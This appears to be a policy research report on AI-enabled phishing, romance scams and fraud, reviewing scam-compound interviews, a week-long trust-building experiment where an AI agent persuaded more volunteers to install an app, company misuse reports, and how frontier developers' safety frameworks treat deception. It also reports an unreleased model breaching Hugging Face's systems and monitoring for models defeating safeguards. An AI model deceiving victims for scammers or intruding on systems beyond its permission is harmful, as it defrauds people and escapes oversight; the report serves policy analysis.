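Long conversations matter most in the romance and investment scams that criminals run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust by text message. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

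All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish their writing, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. None of them reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model for the same work.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the trust-building by itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were both people. One was human, and the other was an AI agent built mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70–80% of their messages.

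The result is striking because the AI beat a human at a task that takes a week, whereas AI at most roughly matched humans in the phishing and voice experiments. But the numbers are small, with about ten volunteers installing the app the AI recommended and four installing the human's. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who may not have tried as hard as a scammer under threat of violence. The two partners also recommended different apps, so some volunteers may have preferred one of them. And installing a free app at a friend's suggestion is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings.

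Even so, the experiment's result fits the volunteers' later description of the AI as a good listener who was always positive. Giving dozens of victims patience and constant attention at once takes a lot of human labor, but an AI model can do it for every victim.

### What AI companies have seen

AI companies publish reports on accounts they ban for misuse. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more automated case, in which a network in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia and a chatbot posing as a receptionist handled the first contact. Human operators using ChatGPT took part in the later conversations and pressed victims for larger and larger payments.

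That network's staff also used ChatGPT for office work. They had it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse the accounts, and write daily reports on how much more each victim might pay. A second network, which posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims, used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police scams at the same time. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Some users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts, which suggests that the network used forced labour as well as AI.

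OpenAI makes modest claims about how much AI adds to these operations. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says that the banned users repeatedly added AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. The February 2026 report compares scams and propaganda campaigns and finds that AI-generated content did not seem to decide which ones succeeded. In the Indonesian dating scam, targeted advertising seems to have mattered a great deal, because a message has to reach the right people before its wording can make any difference.

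AI has played a larger part in some intrusions. Jackson and colleagues summarise two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to break into 17 organisations within a month, steal data and write ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, including finding vulnerabilities, moving through networks and copying data. Jackson and colleagues do not mention deception of employees in either case.

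These cases are hard to reconcile with a prediction O'Neill and Heiding made in May 2025. They expected AI to get better at deceiving people sooner than at breaking into systems, because people overlook small mistakes, whereas a small mistake can make a technical attack fail. They note that in February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI still described state hackers' use of language models as "early-stage, incremental moves". By the end of 2025, the most automated operations Anthropic had found were technical ones.

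Some misuse of AI falls between scams and intrusions. Jackson and colleagues also mention Anthropic's finding that North Koreans with little coding ability used AI to hold engineering jobs at large US companies. Deceiving an employer into paying a salary is fraud, and the job also gives them access to the company's systems. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing, which could be used for scams or intrusions.

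Company reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Each company sees only the misuse it detects on its own products. A criminal who runs an open model on his own computer, as Czybik and colleagues did, doesn't appear in any of these reports. Romance scams are especially hard to detect because most of the messages are innocent on their own. Gressel and colleagues ran such conversations through three widely used content filters, including OpenAI's, and the filters flagged none. Companies also have investigators and outside tips, so they catch more than a filter does, but the cases they catch are probably not a representative sample.

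The reports contain even less evidence about harm. OpenAI's evidence on losses comes mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggest that the dating scam had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Measuring uplift also requires knowing what the same people would have earned without AI, which a company cannot see.

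OpenAI has also said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This counts in AI's favour, but it doesn't show that AI prevents more fraud than it causes, because one scammer's session may produce messages for hundreds of people, and someone who checks a suspicious text may not have been about to fall for it. OpenAI also counted only the scam sessions it recognised.

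### Did criminals need the help?

Sceptics can point out that fraud was already large and profitable before generative AI. Scam compounds already had manuals, scripts and thousands of workers. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a ready-made copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200. If labour is cheap and the templates already work, AI may only replace one cheap input with another.

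The evidence suggests that AI adds little to mass phishing. In the German experiment, a generic AI email did no better than a template from the university's earlier training. AI seems to add more where labour was scarce. Few criminals could have paid a skilled researcher to spend seven minutes on each of several thousand targets. Language skills were scarce too, and the insiders used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Portuguese and other languages they didn't speak well.

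The cost advantage of trafficked workers may not last either. Gressel and colleagues expect it to disappear as AI gets cheaper and police put more pressure on the compounds, because software doesn't need housing and is harder to raid. They still expect people to handle the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, because the insiders considered it too important to leave to a machine. Automation would then bring more victims to that stage, and the number of people experienced in handling it might become the new limit on how many victims can be defrauded.

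A second objection is that a click does not always lead to a loss. The victim may still have to enter a password or approve a payment, and many people stop at that point. None of these experiments measured real losses, and researchers could hardly do so ethically. This is a good reason to distrust dollar figures based on click rates, but a weaker reason to dismiss the comparisons between AI and humans. If the same share of clicks leads to losses in both cases, doubling the clicks doubles the losses. That share could differ, for example if better emails mostly win extra clicks from cautious people who would back out later.

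Filters and banks also stop some attacks. In the study of older adults, a retired physician of 85 who clicked had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. In the 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues had to reword the ordinary spam they had planned to use for their control group because many email programs blocked it.

Spam filters do much worse against messages they haven't seen before. Czybik and colleagues sent their emails past the university's filter during the experiment, then checked separately whether it would have flagged them. It flagged one email out of 3,949. The researchers add that a filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names, so attackers who reuse their infrastructure remain easier to stop.

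AI can also help filter out phishing emails. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show how often it would block real mail.

Banks can help defend against scams that seek a payment by delaying or refusing the transfer, but they have no role when an employee is tricked into giving an intruder a password.

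An intruder also needs fewer victims. A single compromised account can be enough to get into a network, so what matters to him is the chance that at least one person clicks. If n people receive an email and each clicks independently with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the click rates in the German experiment, ten generic AI emails would produce at least one click 31% of the time, and ten personalised ones 65% of the time. With 100 recipients, those chances rise to 98% and almost 100%. Personalisation by AI therefore matters most to an intruder who can approach only a few people, either because he wants to avoid notice or because he needs one particular administrator. If he is willing to email the whole company, an old template will usually get him a click, and the steps after that are harder. For a fraudster who wants payments, personalisation remains useful however many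 people he emails, because each additional victim brings in more money.

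## Where have Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind placed social engineering?

None of the three companies has a capability threshold specifically for phishing or fraud, but all three have rewritten their frameworks since 2023. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a manipulation category five months later. Anthropic never had either category, and it removed cyber attacks from its main policy in February 2026.

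The companies' wording often allows more than one reading. When it does, a company's explanations and release decisions are usually better evidence of what it means than the text alone.

### Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). It called for stronger safeguards once a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, whatever the method. Anthropic started with biological weapons and expected to develop threat models for cyber attacks later, with help from outside experts. An exceptional ability to deceive people could in principle have triggered those safeguards, but Anthropic had not set a threshold for it.

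Version 2.0, of October 2024, introduced capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for the automation of AI research. It put cyber operations on a secondary list of abilities that Anthropic meant to investigate but had no threshold for yet. Version 2.2, of May 2025, kept the entry, which covered the ability to enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were the discovery of new zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), complex malware, and extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect.

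These examples are all technical, but Anthropic did not present the list as complete, and the last example could involve some deception. The Marks & Spencer intruders got in by impersonating someone, so a model that could run a similar operation from start to finish would also have to impersonate someone. A fraud like the one at Arup fits badly because the fraudsters destroyed nothing and entered no network. Version 2.2 therefore seems to cover deception used to gain access in a serious intrusion, but not deception used to obtain payment.

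Anthropic also considered persuasion separately, in a footnote to version 2.0. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky, but thought this ability was too poorly understood to make commitments about.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest. It has four thresholds:

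- significant help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- help for well-resourced teams to develop new ones
- AI systems in trusted positions that could carry out sabotage
- the automation of research, above all AI research

This version has no threshold for cyber attacks, fraud or the use of a model to manipulate people. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 list no change to this, so the thresholds must have been missing since the February rewrite.

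Anthropic's current policy does mention deception, but the concern is models that deceive people without being asked to. Anthropic recommends that developers gather evidence that their models lack "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". A model that writes a scam message at a scammer's request is following instructions, and even excellent evidence that it is honest with users wouldn't show how well it could defraud a third party.

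A large campaign of deception could come under the policy in two other ways. First, once a model passes the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, by any method. Second, Anthropic has to explain how it chose the threats it assessed in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and it may add threats to the four on its list. The first applies only to extremely capable models, and both depend on the meaning of "catastrophic", which Anthropic uses for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The Marks & Spencer attack was far less severe than that, and the Arup fraud was less severe still.

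Severity therefore explains the absence of social engineering better than any view about what counts as cyber. Anthropic has plenty of evidence of cyber misuse, including the espionage campaign it reported, in which AI did most of the tactical work. But it says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It addresses other harms through its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and its research on AI's effects on society.

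Leaving out social engineering affects what Anthropic has to publish. If Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This rule would not require it to publish anything if a model suddenly became better at telephone scams.

Anthropic handles its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which defines catastrophic risk with its own thresholds. Its announcement lists cyber offense among the risks covered, along with CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, but does not list fraud or manipulation. Anthropic therefore still has a cyber category, although someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy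 would conclude that it didn't.

### OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's first framework had a clear category for deception. The December 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. It defined cybersecurity risk as the use of a model to disrupt the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, and persuasion risk as convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them.

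Under this scheme, OpenAI in effect sorted attacks by whether they targeted a person or a machine, so fraud counted as persuasion. Its description of "high" persuasion risk included highly effective large-scale scamming, biased elections, and personalised content that could get someone with special access, for example to a nuclear facility, to take a particular action. The same reasoning extends to deception used to gain access, since a help-desk employee who can reset passwords also has special access.

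The category also affected which models OpenAI could release. OpenAI rated its major models from low to critical in each category, and its rule was to release only those that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. In 2024 it rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, based partly on a test in which one model tried to persuade another to pay it. A high rating would have required further safeguards before release.

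OpenAI ended this arrangement on 15 April 2025 with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria, one of which is severe harm, defined as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not go through the criteria one by one, so it is hard to tell whether persuasion failed only on severity.

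OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples were its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such records might have helped the Arup employee if his video software had checked for them, but they would do little to protect someone from a romance scam carried out by text message.

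OpenAI now addresses persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Nearly everything it wrote about this concerns politics. Its investigators do pursue fraud, and they produced the reports on Cambodian scam networks, but OpenAI did not mention fraud when it explained the change. It removed the only category in its framework that covered scams, apparently because of a judgement about political influence.

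The critics also concentrated on propaganda and on vulnerable people. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who founded a group that detects political deepfakes, told Fortune (2025) that the downgrade was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on technology and media policy, objected that persuasion can be especially dangerous for some people, such as children or those who know little about AI. Her objection applies well to fraud, because a scammer can message thousands of people to find the few who will believe him.

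OpenAI's position has some merit. A model's persuasiveness in a test is a poor guide to the harm it will do, because the same ability has good uses. Fortune cites research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. And if distribution matters more than wording, as OpenAI's investigators found in the campaigns they studied, then monitoring how people use a model may be more informative than measuring how well it argues.

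But monitoring works only where the company can see what users do. In August 2025, OpenAI released models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, and it cannot monitor how those are used. Monitoring is also difficult on OpenAI's own service, since romance scams can pass content filters. A developer loses control of a downloadable model once it is released, and version 2 no longer requires a persuasion test before release.

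### Does OpenAI's cyber category cover phishing?

After April 2025, phishing and fraud could still count for OpenAI if they fell under cybersecurity. Version 2 defines that category broadly, as a model's ability to assist in developing tools and "executing operations for cyberdefense and cyberoffense". The threshold for High capability is narrower. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

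A literal reading of the phrase about bottlenecks supports including spear phishing. Heiding and colleagues took 23 minutes to research a target by hand, and this work limits how many people an attacker can approach. A model that does it in seconds removes a bottleneck. The word "including" also suggests that OpenAI's two examples are not the only ways to reach the threshold.

OpenAI's own explanations, however, emphasize technical intrusion. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes High capability as developing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Deception could fall under the second, but only if it contributed to a difficult intrusion. As evidence of progress, the company cites a rise in scores from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on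 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into practice systems. Such exercises usually have no employees for the model to deceive.

The word "automating" in OpenAI's High threshold is another problem, because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made this point in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), where he also called the threshold "pretty vague". Workers in the scam compounds already use ChatGPT daily but still run the scams themselves.

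Stein-Perlman was not very worried about cyber misuse of models that stay on a company's servers. He expected small-scale misuse to attract attention before large-scale misuse occurred, so the developer could withdraw the model. That expectation is reasonable for a novel kind of attack on infrastructure, but less reassuring for scams. Scams consist of many small cases that look much like those of previous years, so a change may go unnoticed.

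Version 2 explicitly mentions social engineering once. OpenAI has a second tier of "research categories" for risks that don't yet meet its criteria. One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction. Its definition ends with "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". The category has no threshold, and it concerns what a model might do by itself, so it doesn't cover a phishing campaign in which a criminal directs each step, however much the model helps.

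### OpenAI in 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. The new document brought manipulation back, because the EU code requires it. (How the code and the California law treat fraud is a separate question.)

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber offense as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". A model could do this by lowering the barriers for attackers or by increasing the damage they can do. OpenAI's examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. Mass phishing meets part of this definition because it lowers barriers and scales attacks. Social engineering is harder to classify as "sophisticated", because a phone call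 to a help desk is a simple attack even when its results are severe.

OpenAI describes harmful manipulation even more broadly, as risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which would fit almost any scam. But all the examples that follow are political: influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. The document doesn't mention fraud, scams or phishing.

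Even if a scam did count as harmful manipulation, it would make little difference. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It estimates the severity and probability of harm in those three areas but is still developing a way to do so for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". As in 2025, it believes that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing before release.

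OpenAI's framework defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In California, obtaining money by false pretences is a form of theft. A model that defrauded someone without human direction might therefore fall under loss of control, but the same fraud directed by a human has no clear place in the framework.

OpenAI's latest changes to its safety practices were prompted by technical cyber offense. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that another upcoming model, Astra, might have reached its Critical cyber threshold. The company announced the changes on 18 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.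 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the revision as a way to combine safeguards for training and release and to reflect the abilities of future models. It contains nothing about persuasion or fraud.

The rewrite does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework. By this OpenAI meant that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and write exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, said OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, is an overview of existing safeguards such as isolated test environments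 and monitoring.

The Astra episode shows how much a tracked category can matter. The possible Critical rating, together with the Hugging Face breach, led OpenAI to pause one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and to put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity monitored. OpenAI's framework no longer covers persuasion, so no level of skill at deceiving people would trigger comparable measures by itself.

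### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind added a category that OpenAI had just removed. Its Frontier Safety Framework is based on a set of main capability thresholds, which the company calls "critical capability levels".

In version 1.0, of May 2024, Google DeepMind set such levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, but not for manipulation. A model would reach the first cyber level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the second if it could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. Many opportunistic attacks start with a phishing email, so the first level could cover deception used to gain access, although Google DeepMind didn't mention it.

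Version 2.0, released in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model might deliberately undermine human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). As in Anthropic's policy, the concern here is a model deceiving the people who oversee it. One of the cyber levels in version 2.0 was significant help with high-impact attacks, enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more.

A cost test is interesting for phishing because most of the evidence on AI phishing concerns cost. Suppose deception accounts for a share s of what an attack costs, and AI makes that part free. The total cost then falls by a factor of

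1 / (1 − s)

For a tenfold reduction, s has to be at least 0.9. Cheaper phishing alone would rarely achieve that for an intruder who still has to move through a network and deploy ransomware by hand. In a pure payment fraud, deception is nearly the whole cost, so AI could easily pass the version 2.0 test if the fraud counted as a cyber attack, but such frauds were the least likely to be in the test's scope.

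Google DeepMind dropped the cost test seven months later. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a single cyber level, for models that provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The same version introduced harmful manipulation as a category of misuse. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said the company had developed new tests for such manipulation, some with human participants.

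Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) kept the wording of both levels. Google DeepMind still listed it as the newest version in late July, and no later one seems to have appeared since.

Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. OpenAI also calls its own approach exploratory. Both companies think society can do much of the defending. OpenAI cited this as a reason to remove persuasion from its framework. Google DeepMind kept manipulation in its framework, but cited the "viability of social defenses" and the slower pace of the harm as reasons not to demand very costly protection against model theft. Google DeepMind's approach is more cautious because it has to keep checking whether its models have reached the threshold.

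### Does preparing a cyber attack include phishing?

Google DeepMind defines its cyber category as the risk of models assisting in the "development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". In ordinary language, someone who researches a company's staff and writes an email to trick one of them into revealing a password is preparing a cyber attack, and is arguably executing one when he sends it. Deceiving people to gain access therefore fits this definition.

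However, the wording is weak evidence of intent. Google DeepMind uses the same phrase for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It looks like a general phrase for the steps before a disaster, so the company probably did not choose "preparation" with phishing in mind.

Describing a category creates few duties by itself. The duties come with Google DeepMind's critical capability level, which requires high-impact attacks and severe expected harm. A model that only makes the initial deception more likely to succeed can still add to expected harm. Google DeepMind measures the increase against a world without generative AI, which favours counting phishing because the baseline excludes the help criminals already get from existing chatbots.

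Under this wording, an assessor would have good reason to test how much a model helps an attacker get past a help desk, but good phishing emails alone would not put the model over the threshold.

Fraud without an intrusion is harder to place because it depends on whether the fraud is a "cyber attack", a term Google DeepMind's glossary doesn't define. Arup's chief information officer doubted that the fraud against his company was a cyber attack in the strict sense. Since version 3.0, the manipulation category has also been a more obvious place for fraud.

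### Is a scam a high-stakes context?

A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and must result in additional expected harm at severe scale.

Google DeepMind's framework requires high-stakes contexts to be "identified", presumably by the company, but it doesn't list them, and its glossary has no entry for the phrase. They may include large financial decisions, or the company may have had elections and public emergencies in mind. Deciding whether to put one's savings into a cryptocurrency platform is high-stakes by any normal standard, but outsiders can't tell from the text whether a scam qualifies.

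The interaction requirement separates scams in a way that has little to do with how harmful they are. An automated romance scam meets it well, because the victim talks to the model for weeks and comes to trust it. The chatbot receptionist in the Indonesian dating scam meets it only for the first contact, since human workers took over afterwards. If a worker uses a model to translate and polish his messages, the victim is interacting with him, and it's debatable whether she is interacting with the model at all. The Arup employee lost more money than most romance scam victims do, but he watched a recording and had no interaction with a model. A single phishing email would fit just as poorly.

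A narrow reading would thus cover AI that persuades victims directly but not AI that produces material for a scammer to use, such as fake video. Google DeepMind could fairly reply that it wrote the threshold for a model's own power to change people's minds, which is a new danger, and that fake video is a different problem. That position is coherent, but under it the manipulation category covers only some of the fraud that AI makes easier.

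The requirement of severe scale is another obstacle. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but not severe. These seem to suit fraud, which does a lot of damage every year through individually small losses. So far the company has defined such levels only for CBRN risks and for misalignment and machine learning research, though it says it may add others as its threat models develop. A tracked level for cyber or manipulation would let it set requirements for scams without arguing that they are catastrophic.

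### The versions compared

The table groups versions where the relevant wording did not change. "Unclear" in the last column means the text can be read in more than one way.

| Company | Version | Date | How it defines cyber risk | Place of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | September 2023 | No definition; threat models to follow | No category; catastrophic misuse in general |
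| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | "Sophisticated destructive cyber attacks"; under investigation, no threshold | For access: possibly, within a large intrusion. For payment: none |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Cyber offense, as a category for California's law | Fraud and manipulation not among the risks announced |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | None | Only deception by the model itself |
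| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) | December 2023 | Disrupting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems | Persuasion, including large-scale scams |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | Removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Persuasion dropped; social engineering named under long-range autonomy |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | "Large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Unclear; manipulation has political examples and no tiers |
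| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | May 2024 | Automating opportunistic attacks; enabling amateurs to carry out severe ones | No category; phishing possibly under cyber |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | February 2025 | Includes a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks | Only deception by the model itself |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 and 3.1 | September 2025 and April 2026 | Help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack" | For access: probably cyber. For payment: unclear, possibly manipulation |

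## Which AI developers count large-scale fraud as a cyber risk?

Meta has a threshold for fraud and places it under cybersecurity, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no fraud threshold. Since 2025, Meta's framework has listed large-scale scams as a cyber outcome to prevent, along with network intrusions and the exploitation of unknown software flaws. Most other developers define cyber risk by what a model can do to a computer, which leaves out most fraud.

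### Meta's 2025 framework

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, it describes a threat scenario (a way an attacker could cause it) and then the abilities a model would need to make the scenario work.

Jackson and colleagues reproduce the three cyber outcomes: an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software, and widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through "scaled long form fraud and scams". In the threat scenario for fraud, a model automates a scam such as pig butchering from end to end. It wins the victim's trust, evades measures against the scam's infrastructure, coordinates several platforms and moves the money, all for much less than these services cost on the black market.

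Meta says the ability that would enable this kind of fraud is carrying out long tasks alone, not hacking or persuasion. This involves planning many steps, understanding software interfaces and using tools. To replace the staff of the Hong Kong romance ring, for example, a model would have to open accounts, find victims, keep track of weeks of conversation, operate the fake investment platform and transfer the proceeds.

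A model would have had to be very capable to reach this threshold. Meta counted only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that only made human scammers more productive would not have qualified. The comparison with black-market prices was also demanding, because the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. If a model reached the highest threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it.

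### Defining cyber risk by outcome or by hacking skill

A definition based on hacking skill misses romance scams, because a model can run them without finding software flaws, writing malware or moving through a network. Under a definition based on outcomes, the developer first decides which harms to prevent and then identifies how AI could cause them. If those harms include widespread financial loss, fraud is an obvious way to cause it.

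An outcome-based definition can still exclude fraud if the developer considers only attacks on computers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to begin with the most severe outcomes, but the examples in its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) are destructive attacks on critical infrastructure and economic damage from data breaches. The paper also suggests studying past catastrophes such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm, both malicious programs that spread by themselves. A team that studied only such cases would be unlikely to consider scams such as pig butchering.

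xAI's 2025 framework has the same limitation. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines catastrophic misuse by the number of deaths or the amount of damage, but counts only harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. A scam that cost its victims just as much would not qualify.

Jackson and colleagues also collected the thresholds of four other developers, in versions from 2024 and 2025. G42 is a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and Magic is an American start-up that builds AI for programming. None of the thresholds mentions phishing or fraud, so the last two columns are an interpretation of each threshold's wording.

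| Developer | What the model must make possible | Deception for access | Deception for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Highly disruptive or destructive cyber attacks by people with low to medium skill | Possibly | No |
| Amazon | Discovery of valuable new vulnerabilities and automated exploitation, by people with moderate skill | No | No |
| G42 | Automated, powerful offensive cyber operations that could cause critical damage | Possibly | Probably not |
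| Magic | Effective cyber offense, such as a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days | Possibly | No |

Microsoft's threshold could cover phishing more easily than the others. Its examples are new zero-day exploits and complex malware "or other tactics, techniques, and procedures", security specialists' term for anything an attacker does. A model could therefore meet the threshold by helping a novice deceive a help desk and then shut down a retailer. The Arup fraud falls outside the threshold because it did not disrupt or destroy anything.

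One of Magic's examples is gaining access to a major government's classified information. Magic does not specify the method, so spear phishing an official might count. G42's "critical damage" could include a company losing a very large sum, but calling a fraudulent payment request an offensive cyber operation would stretch the term.

### What Meta changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the fraud outcome. That outcome now covers large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" through fraud, extortion and scams. Meta gives no figure for "significant".

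Meta's threshold now requires much less help from a model. The model only has to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Automating part of a scam, such as choosing victims, writing messages or moving funds, can be enough if scams grow significantly as a result. Meta also dropped the comparison with black-market prices and now looks for a significant saving in cost or time over what is possible without frontier AI.

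The difference matters for scams that combine human and AI work. A model that only helped scam workers with translation and scripts would not have met the 2025 test, but it could meet the 2026 test if the saving were large enough.

Meta also relaxed its rules for models that reach a threshold at the same time. In 2025, its rule was not to release a high-risk model. It may now release one once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. At the critical level, the rule changed from stopping development to continuing it with safeguards.

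Meta also gives more specific examples of abilities that would enable large-scale fraud. One is moving and laundering money through chains of accounts while avoiding the controls meant to catch it. Another is running tens of thousands of realistic accounts across social media and financial services. Meta deals with fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which may explain why it thought of fraud when other developers did not.

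The new framework treats deception for access separately. Meta lists "scaled spear-phishing" among the abilities that could enable a cyberattack with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, the first of its three cyber outcomes. An attack like the one on Marks & Spencer would come under the first outcome and a romance scam under the third. The two outcomes overlap somewhat, because the fraud scenario also includes phishing and impersonation. The Arup case is harder to place, because it was an impersonation but a single recorded video call is hardly long-form fraud, and it would count as "scaled" only if it were one of many.

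Fraud doesn't clearly meet Meta's own criteria for inclusion in its framework. A risk must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible in the same form without general-purpose AI, and either immediate in its effects or beyond remedy. Fraud was already causing enormous losses before generative AI, so it can meet the third criterion only if AI makes it much larger or cheaper. The fourth is harder to meet because losses from scams build up one victim at a time, and Meta says it handles harms outside the framework if they "unfold gradually" or can be partly remedied. Meta could argue that victims rarely recover money sent in cryptocurrency, but it doesn't explain how fraud meets the criteria.

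Meta was still using the April framework in July 2026. The company promises to update it at least every twelve months, so this version is probably still in force.

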